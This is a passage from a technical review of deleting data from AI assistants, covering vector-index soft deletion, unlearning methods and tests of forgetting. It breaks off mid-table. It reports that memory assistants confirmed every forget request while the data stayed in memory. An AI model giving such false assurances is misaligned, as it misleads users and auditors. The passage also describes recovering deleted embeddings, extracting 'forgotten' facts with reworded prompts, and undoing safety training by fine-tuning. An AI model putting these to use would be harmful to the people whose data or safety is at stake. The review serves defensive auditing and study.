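The best available estimate of a takedown's effect comes from comparing the second and third columns. Removing the document that contained the answer reduced correct answers by 28 to 72 percentage points, to roughly the level without retrieval or below it. Some of the remaining refusals were weak, in that the model declined only because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous.

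Harm can be measured by how many responses are unsafe as well as by how many are correct. When separate filters classified the responses, Qwen still gave more unsafe ones with on-topic documents than with none, while Gemma and Llama returned to about their usual rate or below. These results fit surprisingly well with those of Nawal and colleagues, where the same Qwen model was among those most affected by pages of warnings, Gemma-3-12B showed no increase, and Llama-3.1-8B showed only a small one. How much harm an apparently safe index can do therefore seems to depend heavily on the model the operator connects to it.

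Most of these models are small, and all are now old. Among the larger commercial models, pages of warnings raised average harm by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found that web search lowered the accuracy of a more recent model, GPT-5.3 Instant, by up to 8 percentage points on questions about bias and safety. The questions were multiple-choice, so the result is little evidence of whether the model would help with a harmful act.

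Part of the effect comes from giving the model the harmful request before it fetches the page. When Nawal and colleagues had the eight open models fetch the same pages in response to a harmless instruction, and gave them the harmful request only afterwards, average harm fell from 2.66 to 2.44. This was still well above the 1.80 without retrieval, and the change made answers from DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, more harmful.

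## Checking that an index deletion worked

Suppose the operator deletes the employee's accident report and the database confirms the deletion within milliseconds. The employee then asks the assistant about her accident, and it finds nothing. The report may still be in storage. Many databases confirm a deletion as soon as they have marked the record as deleted, and a search can miss a record that is still there. Both problems come from the way these databases arrange embeddings.

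### The graph inside a vector database

Comparing a query with every embedding is too slow for a large collection, so many vector databases (software that stores and searches embeddings) use a structure called Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW). *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced it. Each embedding is a node in a graph, linked to a limited number of similar nodes. The bottom layer of the graph contains every node, and each higher layer contains a random sample of the one below.

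A search starts in the sparse top layer and moves from node to node, always towards the query. When no neighbour is closer, it drops down a layer and continues from there. Doubling the collection adds only a small, roughly constant amount of work. The search is approximate and sometimes misses a close match.

When a record is added, its node and the neighbouring nodes link to each other, and any neighbour that now has too many links drops some. Removing a node is harder, because searches for other records may pass through it. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) reports an experiment that repeatedly deleted a random 5% of a million embeddings, along with their links, and then added them back. The collection was the same after every cycle, but searches kept getting less accurate. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) proves that linking all of a deleted node's neighbours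 to one another preserves the search. For a node with 32 neighbours, that could require 496 links, but HNSW limits how many links each node can have.

Soft deletion avoids this problem because the node stays in the graph, and other searches can still pass through it. *MERIT* (2026) reports that marking a node as deleted is almost instantaneous, but links to it remain until a later clean-up.

How long deleted data stays in an index depends on the product. The vector database Weaviate has a default clean-up interval of 300 seconds, but cleaning a large index takes longer, according to its *Vector index* documentation. Microsoft told a developer that Azure's search service cleans up deleted documents as new ones arrive, with no set retention period. An index that receives no new documents may therefore keep its deleted ones for a long time.

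Repeated deletion can also hide live records. In some HNSW software, a new record replaces a deleted one, which can cut the last link leading to a neighbour. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) deleted and re-added 5% of a standard collection about 3,000 times. By the end, searches could no longer reach 3% to 4% of the records, even with broader search settings, although nobody had deleted them. If an auditor searches for the accident report and finds nothing, the report may therefore still be in the index.

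### What soft deletion leaves in storage

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) asked what an intruder could recover from a database's files after getting access to them, for instance through a misconfigured cloud account or a stolen backup. They put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems, ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, and deleted 10% of the passages.

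In ChromaDB, looking up a deleted record returned nothing, but the files were the same size as before. The researchers extracted all 500 deleted embeddings from the index file, and they were practically identical to the originals.

The evidence from the other two systems is weaker. The researchers used a type of FAISS index that has no working delete function, so they treated 500 records as deleted without removing them. They could not read Weaviate's files and inferred that the data was still there because storage had grown from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes. But according to a reply on Weaviate's support forum, the database does not free space immediately even after it has cleared every deletion marker. The experiment therefore shows that deleted embeddings survive in ChromaDB, but not whether they survive in Weaviate.

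A model can be trained to guess at the text behind an embedding, even though people can't read the embedding directly. The researchers scored the guesses with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original word sequence reappears.

| Deleted records | Number | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | 0.207 | Not broken down |
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places |
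| Invented clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| Simulated patient histories (Synthea) | 1,000 | 0.290 | All age and gender markers |
| Real intensive-care notes (MIMIC-III) | 100 | about 0.005 | Almost nothing |

These guesses are far from exact copies of the original text. When the researchers added so much noise to the Wikipedia embeddings that nothing of the originals remained, the model still wrote fluent text that scored about 0.073. A score of 0.085 is therefore weak evidence that the wording survived.

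The recovered names are better evidence. Given 200 random embeddings, the model often produced a name but never a correct surname. In a test of 50 deleted records whose names appeared nowhere in the remaining data, it recovered identifying details from nine.

The near-zero result on real notes matters most to a hospital, since those notes are closest to what it would need to delete. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute the result to the guessing model, which had learned from text resembling Wikipedia. Further training on medical notes raised the score to only 0.077, about what noise achieved on Wikipedia. A different way of generating the text raised it to 0.232, though only on the notes that the researchers retained for that test. Relying on the first result would be unwise, because an intruder can keep a stolen file until a better model is available.

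### Encrypting the embeddings and discarding the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key. Each user has a separate key, so one person's deletion does not affect anyone else's data. Without the key, the stored numbers look like random noise, and no future guessing model can use them. Processing 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and recovery of personal details fell to zero. The operator's software also produces a signed record, which is evidence that it logged a key change but not that every copy is gone.

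The method fails if the key still exists. SQLite, a widely used small database, leaves deleted rows in its file until something overwrites them, so a key stored there can remain after it is deleted. The researchers recommend separate hardware for the keys. The encrypted nodes also stay in the graph but now contain noise. In the researchers' comparison, 90.4% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 100% under soft deletion.

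Their comparison is unfair to the older method of rebuilding the index. They give rebuilding no credit for protection because an intruder may have copied the file beforehand. But the same intruder would defeat encryption too, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Against someone who arrives after the deletion, a rebuild also works if the operator securely erases the old file, though it is much slower.

Encrypting embeddings when they first enter storage would be a bigger improvement. Destroying one key would then make the backups unreadable as well, as long as no backup contained the key. The search software would still need decrypted embeddings in memory to compare them with queries.

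### Whether a deleted passage still influences searches

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) makes the bolder claim that a deleted record still influences what a system retrieves, because adding the record changed the links between its neighbours and deleting it does not change them back. Observing this influence would not require access to files.

They first confirmed that ordinary deletion worked. In 270 trials across five databases, a deleted record never appeared among the top 40 results.

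In the main experiment, the researchers filled ChromaDB with 500 invented personal records containing medical details. They chose 18 records as targets and built the index three times, which gave 54 trials. In each trial, they found a query that returned the target first and recorded the top five results before and after deleting the target. They then averaged the embeddings of each set of five results and measured the distance between the two averages, which they call drift.

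Deleting the target produced a median drift of 0.1522. As a control, the researchers deleted a similar record that was not among the top five, which produced a drift of 0.0412. Deleting the target caused the larger drift in 53 of the 54 trials. They conclude that the target had left a residue in the graph.

The trouble is that removing the top result changes the top five all by itself. The target drops out and the sixth-best record moves up. If nothing else changes, then:

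drift = ‖x − n‖ / 5

Here x is the target's embedding, n is the replacement's, and ‖x − n‖ is the distance between them. A perfect search with no graph would show the same drift. A value of 0.1522 corresponds to a distance of 0.76, or a cosine similarity of about 0.71, since these embeddings all have length 1. That similarity is ordinary for two short medical records. The control removes nothing from the top five, so it cannot separate this replacement effect from any residue.

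The paper's worked example has the same flaw. It takes three points on a plane, swaps one for another and calculates a drift of 0.188, which the paper attributes to paths left behind by the deleted record. But the example contains no paths, and the drift comes entirely from the swap.

The researchers also rebuilt the index from scratch without the target and again measured a drift of 0.1522, with the same confidence interval. They take this to mean that rebuilding failed to remove the residue. A better explanation is that the measured drift included little or no residue, since an index built without a record can't have been shaped by it.

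They report that their own repair method cut the drift to 0.0012. With the target gone, the formula would give a drift that small only if the replacement were almost identical to the target, so this figure presumably comes from a different comparison.

A better experiment would start with two indexes, one built from the 499 other records and one built from all 500. The researchers would delete the target from the second index and run the same queries on both. A difference between the results could be residue only if it were larger than the difference between two clean indexes, because HNSW assigns nodes to layers at random. An index that never contained the target is easy to build in a laboratory, although, as Mukkuzhi and colleagues say, nobody can observe one in a deployed system such as a hospital's live database. Their rebuilt index was already close to one. They compared its results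 with those from before the deletion, but they should have used those from after it.

Some residual influence may well exist. The control's drift of 0.0412 is odd, because an exact search would have returned the same five records, giving a drift of zero. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared soft deletion with true deletion in a small FAISS index and found that 95% of the result sets differed, but they had no second clean index to show how much of that difference was ordinary variation.

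Even if the effect is real, it is a minor privacy risk compared with readable files. It does not reveal the deleted text, and anyone making the comparison needs the results from before the deletion, which included the record.

### Summaries and requests made in conversation

Assistants with long-term memory are harder to check than a plain document index, because the memory software keeps rewriting what users tell it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in users' chat histories and let the software summarise the histories. They then deleted the codes from the original messages and tried to extract them from the assistant.

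The codes came back from the summaries in 20% to 22% of cases, about as often as when nothing had been deleted. The rate fell to zero when the researchers rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, purged the code from every level of memory, or replaced it everywhere with a redaction marker.

This is much lower than the rate of about two thirds that Saleh and colleagues found, but only because these summaries had already left out most of the codes. Summaries are meant to keep details like a real address or illness, so more could remain after deletion in practice. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, counted only exact matches, and did not look for leftovers in embeddings or caches.

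Rewriting a summary also requires provenance, and *Always-On Agents* points out that software which condenses messages may have destroyed it.

These experiments assume that somebody issues a delete command, but most users will just tell the assistant to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 135 such requests in 50 long invented conversations. They also made a version of each conversation with small talk in place of the requests, so that a system could not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

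No system completely fulfilled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The strict standard required the assistant to stop giving the information, resist five kinds of attempt to extract it, remain able to learn a similar fact, and still answer questions about unrelated facts. The separate scores, which the table gives as percentages for the six memory systems running on GPT-5.6-Luna, are also poor.

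| Memory system | Forgot the target | Resisted extraction | Kept unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 80.0 |
| Naive RAG | 14.7 | 12.9 | 67.3 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 18.7 | 82.7 |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 18.0 | 88.0 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 | 24.7 | 59.3 |
| LangMem | 37.9 | 25.6 | 20.0 |

Most of the requests never led to a deletion. Naive RAG, a plain searchable store of messages, has no way to delete anything, so it stored "please forget my address" as another message. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them. LangMem did delete facts, including some that no request had mentioned, such as a user's street address.

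Requests to replace an old fact with a new one looked much more successful because the assistants usually gave the new value. But the old value was still in memory, and the researchers could often extract it.

An auditor should give no weight to a chatbot's assurance that it has forgotten something. In the test conversations, the assistant confirmed every request to forget. The conversations were synthetic and another language model graded the answers, although its grades matched human grades on 98 of 100 sampled items.

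A badly designed test can make a failed deletion look successful. In one version of their experiment, Saleh and colleagues instructed the model to put the secret code in one field of its reply, but their scoring program searched a different field. The program could therefore record the code as not recovered even when it appeared in the reply. Testers should keep the full replies and search all of the text.

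### Withdrawn pages in a search cache

A copy may also remain in another company's cache. The security company Lasso (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot could give out material from private code repositories on GitHub. The repositories had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached them.

One of the exposed repositories was Lasso's own, which the company had briefly left public by mistake, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. Anyone who visited its GitHub address afterwards saw a "page not found" error, but Copilot could still retrieve the contents.

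In a research post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lasso counted 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organisations, containing more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. Making a repository private did not remove the copy in Bing's cache, so an owner who checked only GitHub would have thought the problem solved. The sensible response to a leaked key is to cancel it, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

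### A checklist for index deletions

The tester should run each search both before and after the deletion. If a search did not return the accident report while it was in the index, failing to return it later is not evidence that the deletion worked. It also helps to check the retrieved passages as well as the assistant's answer, because the model may refuse to answer or may answer from its weights.

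| Check | What to do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Request the record and its passages by identifier, then search for a distinctive phrase | Soft-deleted data that the database hides |
| Paraphrase search | Ask about the content in several wordings and languages, and read every retrieved passage | Records that the graph search cannot reach |
| Cache | Repeat questions that users asked before the deletion, with the cache on and off | Caches run by other companies |
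| Replica | Repeat the lookup on each server separately | A server that is offline and reconnects later |
| Backup | Restore a backup on an isolated machine, reapply the recorded deletions and repeat the lookup | Copies made outside the backup schedule |
| Storage inspection | After clean-up, look for the original text and embedding in the stored files, and for any discarded key | Copies that somebody took earlier |
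| Retest after re-indexing | Repeat the other checks after the software next processes the source documents | Anything that a later update brings back |

To inspect the storage, the tester needs a copy of the embedding to look for. An operator handling an erasure request should therefore finish the inspection before destroying the last reference copy, or test the procedure on a dummy record. The Weaviate result shows that checking file size is not a good substitute for this inspection.

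Xu and colleagues sensibly hold that a deletion can't pass if any inspection fails, and that the claim of removal is unsupported if an inspection is missing. A company that rents its database usually can't inspect the files or the replicas. It can say that the accident report no longer appears in searches, but it needs evidence from the supplier before it can tell the employee that the data has been erased.

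## Changing the weights to remove knowledge

Suppose the company had also trained its assistant on internal documents, including the accident report. The assistant may then still name the injured employee after the company removes the report from the index. To prevent this, the company can use exact unlearning, which comes with a guarantee, or approximate unlearning, which may take only hours but usually comes without one.

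### Exact unlearning

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the software starts from random weights and shuffles the documents. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define exact unlearning by comparing distributions of models:

U(A(D ∪ {d}), d) has the same distribution as A(D)

A is the training procedure, d is the record to remove, D is the rest of the data and U is the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if training on D and d with A and then applying U gives the same distribution of models as training on D alone. The finished model then contains no information about whether d was in the training data. Comparing weights can't show whether unlearning was exact, because models trained on the same data can have different weights. Liu writes that "the algorithm is the proof", so the evidence for exact unlearning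 is the procedure itself.

The simplest procedure is to discard the model and retrain without the unwanted record. This can be affordable if the record entered late in training. A company that bought a finished model and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller collection) can return to the purchased version and repeat the fine-tuning without the accident report. Repeating the original training usually costs far more.

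Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues call SISA, limits how much retraining a removal request requires. The operator divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. Within each shard, the operator starts training on one slice of the data, adds the others one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. The system combines the models' outputs by vote. Only one model was trained on the record to be removed, so the operator retrains only that model, starting from the last save before the record's slice was added.

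For a single request, S shards and R slices make retraining up to (R + 1)S/2 times faster. With the researchers' 20 shards and 50 slices, that limit is 510 times. The measured gains were much smaller because there were more requests: 4.63 times for 8 requests on shopping records, 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If requests fall at random, 8 of them affect about 7 of the 20 shards, and 39 affect about 17.

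Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the two simpler tasks but by 19 on ImageNet, where each model trained on a twentieth of the data, which was too little for good performance. Starting each model from one pretrained on other images reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee doesn't cover those images.

Lizzo and Heck consider sharding rarely practical for large language models, because the operator must build the training system around it from the start and store far more. With the 20 shards and 50 slices above, the operator must save 1,000 sets of weights, which take up 16 terabytes for a modest model of 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Every answer also requires running 20 models. Sharding works badly for anything that appears in many documents. The 147 or more documents that contain "Never Gonna Give You Up" would almost certainly reach all 20 shards if they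 were assigned at random, so removing that one song would mean retraining all 20 models.

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the model, but it is not a substitute for removing data. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the limit is never zero, because a model that no record affected would have learned nothing. A more realistic option for a large developer is to collect removal requests and leave the data out of the next model. Liu suggests that policymakers could set deadlines for this periodic retraining.

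### The objective behind approximate methods

Approximate methods start from the existing model and continue training it, but with a different goal. Training always works by reducing a number called the loss. Xu and colleagues write the loss that most unlearning methods use as a sum of three terms:

J(θ′) = λ_f · L_forget(θ′) + λ_r · L_retain(θ′) + γ · Ω(θ′, θ)

Here θ is the original weights and θ′ the new ones. The forget term falls as the model loses the material in the forget set. The retain term rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. The optional last term penalises moving far from the original model. The multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts, and engineers usually choose them by trial and error.

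The forget and retain terms often push the same weights in opposite directions. Changing the multipliers alters the strength of each push but not its direction, so no setting removes the conflict completely. The methods below differ mainly in their forget term.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the next word of a document less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. It usually updates every weight and needs only the forget set. Its forget term is the average of log P_θ′(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer y.

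This term has no minimum. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the loss keeps decreasing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The weights keep changing, and because the model uses the same weights for everything else, it loses its other abilities too.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse and propose a forget term that levels off. For one example, the loss in negative preference optimisation (NPO) is:

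L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = P_θ′(y | x) / P_θ(y | x)

The ratio r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β controls how soon the loss levels off. In this example, the answer is the injured employee's name and β is 1. The table shows both losses as the name becomes less probable, with the gradient-ascent loss measured from its starting value.

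| Ratio r | Gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | Strength of NPO's push, relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

The last column is 2r/(1 + r), the factor by which NPO scales each gradient-ascent step when β is 1. By the third row the name is a thousand times less probable than it was originally, which is enough for most purposes. Reducing the probability further gains almost nothing under NPO, and its steps have shrunk nearly to zero. Under gradient ascent, moving from the third row to the fourth gains as much as reaching the third did, and the steps are still at full strength. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically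 under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

They tested both on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can teach them all to one model and train a second model that has never seen the ones to be forgotten, which serves as the standard of comparison. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to that standard at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping at the best step would avoid the deterioration, but that step varied from case to case with no visible pattern.

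When the task was to forget 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept the model useful and passed the benchmark's test. A model passes if a statistical comparison finds no significant difference between it and the properly trained model. Passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test on at most 300 questions can easily miss a difference. The experiments used the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and ran on two A100 data-centre chips.

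NPO needs a forget set, the original model's probabilities and, in practice, a retain set. It lowers the probability of the right answer without specifying a replacement. In the TOFU examples, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. Such errors are harmless when the author is invented, but an assistant could do new harm by blaming the accident on a different employee.

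### Redirecting the model's internal representations

Gradient ascent and NPO need the exact words the model should stop producing. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone design a virus, so researchers working on hazardous knowledge usually target the activations instead, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, give its loss as:

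L_RMU = E_forget ‖a′(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖a′(x) − a(x)‖²

E is an average over the forget or retain set, a(x) is the original model's activations on text x at a chosen layer, and a′(x) is the updated model's. The vector u points in a random direction, and c makes it large. The updated model therefore produces noise at that layer for hazardous text and the same activations as before for ordinary text. An early version of the method calculated a more meaningful direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at penetration testing" from those for "You are a novice at penetration testing".

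RMU changes only three layers, which saves memory. Its forget set consisted of biology papers and passages from GitHub, and its retain set was Wikipedia text. The researchers did not train on the test questions. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, the early version cut accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the security questions. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On Yi, a model with 34 billion weights, MMLU accuracy fell by nearly 4 points.

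These averages don't show that the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators need. The researchers found that Wikipedia worked better as a retain set than harmless biology text, which was so closely related to the hazardous material that it taught the model that material again. They did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

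Circuit breaking uses the same idea to block harmful output of any kind. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found a random target unnecessary. Their forget term is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text, with negative values set to zero. Once the activations are at right angles, this term is zero and stops changing the model, much as in NPO.

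The software trains small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and leaves the original weights frozen. The training data consists of harmful replies and a retain set of ordinary conversations. If the model already refuses harmful requests, the researchers remove the requests from the examples, because otherwise the model would refuse and never produce the activations that need changing. They also add refusals to the retain set. On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. A score for conversational quality fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

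Circuit breaking is closer to suppression than to unlearning, because it is meant to interrupt harmful answers, whatever the model knows. Researchers have also used it to remove knowledge, but the results are mixed and depend heavily on the forget set. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, applied it to Mistral 7B. With a biology forget set chosen by experts, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 67.5% to 28.0% and general ability held steady. With the experts' security set, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 50.2% to 3.7%.

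The researchers then used a language model instead of experts to produce the forget set. Given only the name of a subject, GPT-4o-mini divided it into ten areas, listed points for readers from primary school to PhD level, and wrote 4,000 short textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set. With this set, circuit breaking removed the security knowledge just as well, and the mathematics score stayed at 47.7%. The generated set did worse when the researchers used RMU on Llama 3, leaving accuracy on hazardous biology at 49.2%, compared with 27.8% for the experts' set. An operator should therefore try several forget sets and test abilities unrelated to the target.

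### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing replaces one answer with another, as in the earlier example of Marie Curie and krypton. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to remove knowledge by making the new answer a refusal, such as "I don't know". This requires very little data, since most editing methods need only a list of questions and matching refusals, with no retain set.

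AlphaEdit changes selected weights, as ROME and MEMIT do, but only in directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged. GRACE and WISE store edits in an added memory, so they suppress a fact but leave it in the original weights.

The researchers removed 40 well-known facts from Llama 2 7B. The table shows how much of the correct answer still appeared in the model's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.82.

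| Method | Facts to remove | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |

ROME and MEMIT broke the model, as plain gradient ascent did. Both work poorly over long series of edits, though combining several questions into one with a single refusal largely fixed this. AlphaEdit looks best here, but it did worse on a set of invented contracts learned through fine-tuning. Its score on the contracts that should have stayed fell from 1.0 to 0.25, while gradient ascent with a retain term kept the score at 0.80. WISE did well on Llama but erased most of the other facts on Mistral.

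### Newer methods

KUDA, from Fang and colleagues, tries to avoid the conflict between forgetting and retaining. It first measures which layers contribute most to recalling facts and picks a block of neighbouring ones. It then changes a single matrix in each chosen layer to push the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Before each update, it removes the part of the change that would most affect the model's behaviour on the retain set.

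The table gives their results on the WMDP biology and security questions combined. All the methods used a retain term. Perfect removal would lower the first score to 25% and leave the second unchanged.

| Model | Method | Hazardous questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| | Gradient ascent | 26.9 | 33.0 |
| | NPO | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| | RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| | KUDA | 28.0 | 57.1 |
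| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.8 | 63.3 |
| | RMU | 27.7 | 58.3 |
| | KUDA | 26.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 56.5 | 73.0 |
| | RMU | 35.3 | 60.0 |
| | KUDA | 27.1 | 68.9 |

NPO worked on invented authors but not on a whole subject. RMU and KUDA performed almost equally on Zephyr, the model for which RMU's designers tuned it, but RMU did much worse on Qwen3, removing less and lowering general knowledge by 13 points. Settings that work on one model evidently can't be relied on for another. Protecting the subjects closest to a hazard remains difficult. With harmless biology and security text as the retain set, general knowledge fell further under both methods, to 51.9% with RMU and 54.5% with KUDA.

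KUDA takes little compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, finding the layers took about three hours, and each pass of weight updates took about eight minutes. An operator has to find the layers only once per model.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses no forget set. The operator specifies only what to keep, such as medicine, and the model loses everything else. The model generates text that serves as a sample of what it knows, and the software trains it to give every possible next token equal probability on that text. At the same time, the software trains the model normally on medical questions and answers. When a user's question produces near-uniform predictions, the system replaces the resulting gibberish with a fixed refusal.

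On OLMo 2 7B, the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded fell from 29.2% to 0.3%. Conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples raised it to 42.1%. The researchers attribute this to the disguise, which makes a harmful request resemble the ordinary text that conventional unlearning spares. Accuracy on medical questions fell from 50.6% to 47.5%.

The model lost everything else, as intended. Its score on school mathematics fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score dropped to the level of guessing. This could suit a hospital's medical assistant but not a general chatbot. It may also not suit virology, for two reasons. The model kept some of its ability to answer questions close to the retained subject, and a question about growing a pathogen is close to medicine. The tests also used general sets of harmful questions, most of which are presumably far from medicine.

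*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes software that redirects activations while the model is running instead of changing the weights. On Zephyr, it cut accuracy on the security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU fell by less than a point. These scores are about as good as RMU's, but everything the model learned is still in its weights, and whoever runs the model can switch the redirection off.

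### Choosing a method

An operator choosing a method should first consider what it has to guarantee, because this rules out the most options. If it has promised that a record has no remaining influence on the model, only exact unlearning is sufficient. The next consideration is access to the weights, since a company that only rents its model can't use any method in this section. Budget is a smaller concern because most approximate methods take much less compute than training a model.

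| Situation | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The record entered during fine-tuning and a guarantee is necessary | Repeat the fine-tuning without it | One fine-tuning run |
| The record entered during the original training and a guarantee is necessary | Leave it out of the next model and suppress it until then | A wait, or a full training run |
| Requests are frequent and the operator is designing a small model from scratch | Sharded training | Storage and some accuracy |
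| A few facts should go and no retain set exists | AlphaEdit | Damage to other facts, especially fine-tuned ones |
| Particular documents should go and a retain set exists | NPO with a retain term | Fluent false answers |
| A hazardous subject should go from a general model | RMU or KUDA | Neighbouring subjects |
| The model serves one narrow purpose | Exclusive unlearning | All other abilities |
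| The model should stop giving harmful answers, whatever it knows | Circuit breaking | The knowledge may remain |

The table leaves out plain gradient ascent because every alternative is better. It also leaves out filtering the training data, because that has to happen before the model exists.

The approximate methods need more caution if the operator plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Sasaki and colleagues raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40% by fine-tuning their model on 400 ordinary examples. The experiments also used small models, with at most 34 billion weights, so an operator with a much bigger one should expect to search for the right layers and settings again.

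## Testing whether the weights have forgotten

After unlearning the accident report, the company could ask its assistant who was injured. A refusal would be a good sign, but only for that one question. The assistant might still give the injured employee's name if someone rewords the question, asks it a hundred times or trains the model a little further.

### What the standard benchmarks measure

TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors, has 20 questions about each. Researchers try to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, then compare it with a model that was never trained on them. For each question, they measure the probability each model assigns to some wrong answers relative to a correct one. A statistical test compares the two models' results, and its p-value is called forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. A second score, model utility,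 measures how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

MUSE, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria. The model should no longer continue the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should also keep its other knowledge, and the method should still work when there is a lot of text to remove and when removal requests are repeated.

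WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). It comes with texts for the model to forget and texts for it to retain. Unlearning counts as successful if accuracy falls to about 25%, the level of guessing, while the MMLU score stays high. A score of 25% is ambiguous, however, because WMDP has no comparison model that never learned the subject. The tested model may have lost the knowledge or only become bad at picking the right letter.

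*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that these benchmarks detect suppression well but can't certify removal. None of the method families it reviewed produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

### Rewording the questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, tested how reliably a good TOFU score indicates forgetting. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 authors, then applied six methods to it. Four change the weights: NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the model's input, so they are forms of suppression. The researchers presented the study in a November 2026 post on Microsoft Research's blog, *Forgotten, or just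 hidden?*

They then stress-tested the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions about the two authors the models were meant to forget. A second model reworded each question in eight styles, including role play, claims of authority, hypothetical scenarios and multiple choice, and revised the attempts that failed. A third model, the judge, scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

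| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 10 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Leaks under reworded questions, 2 authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
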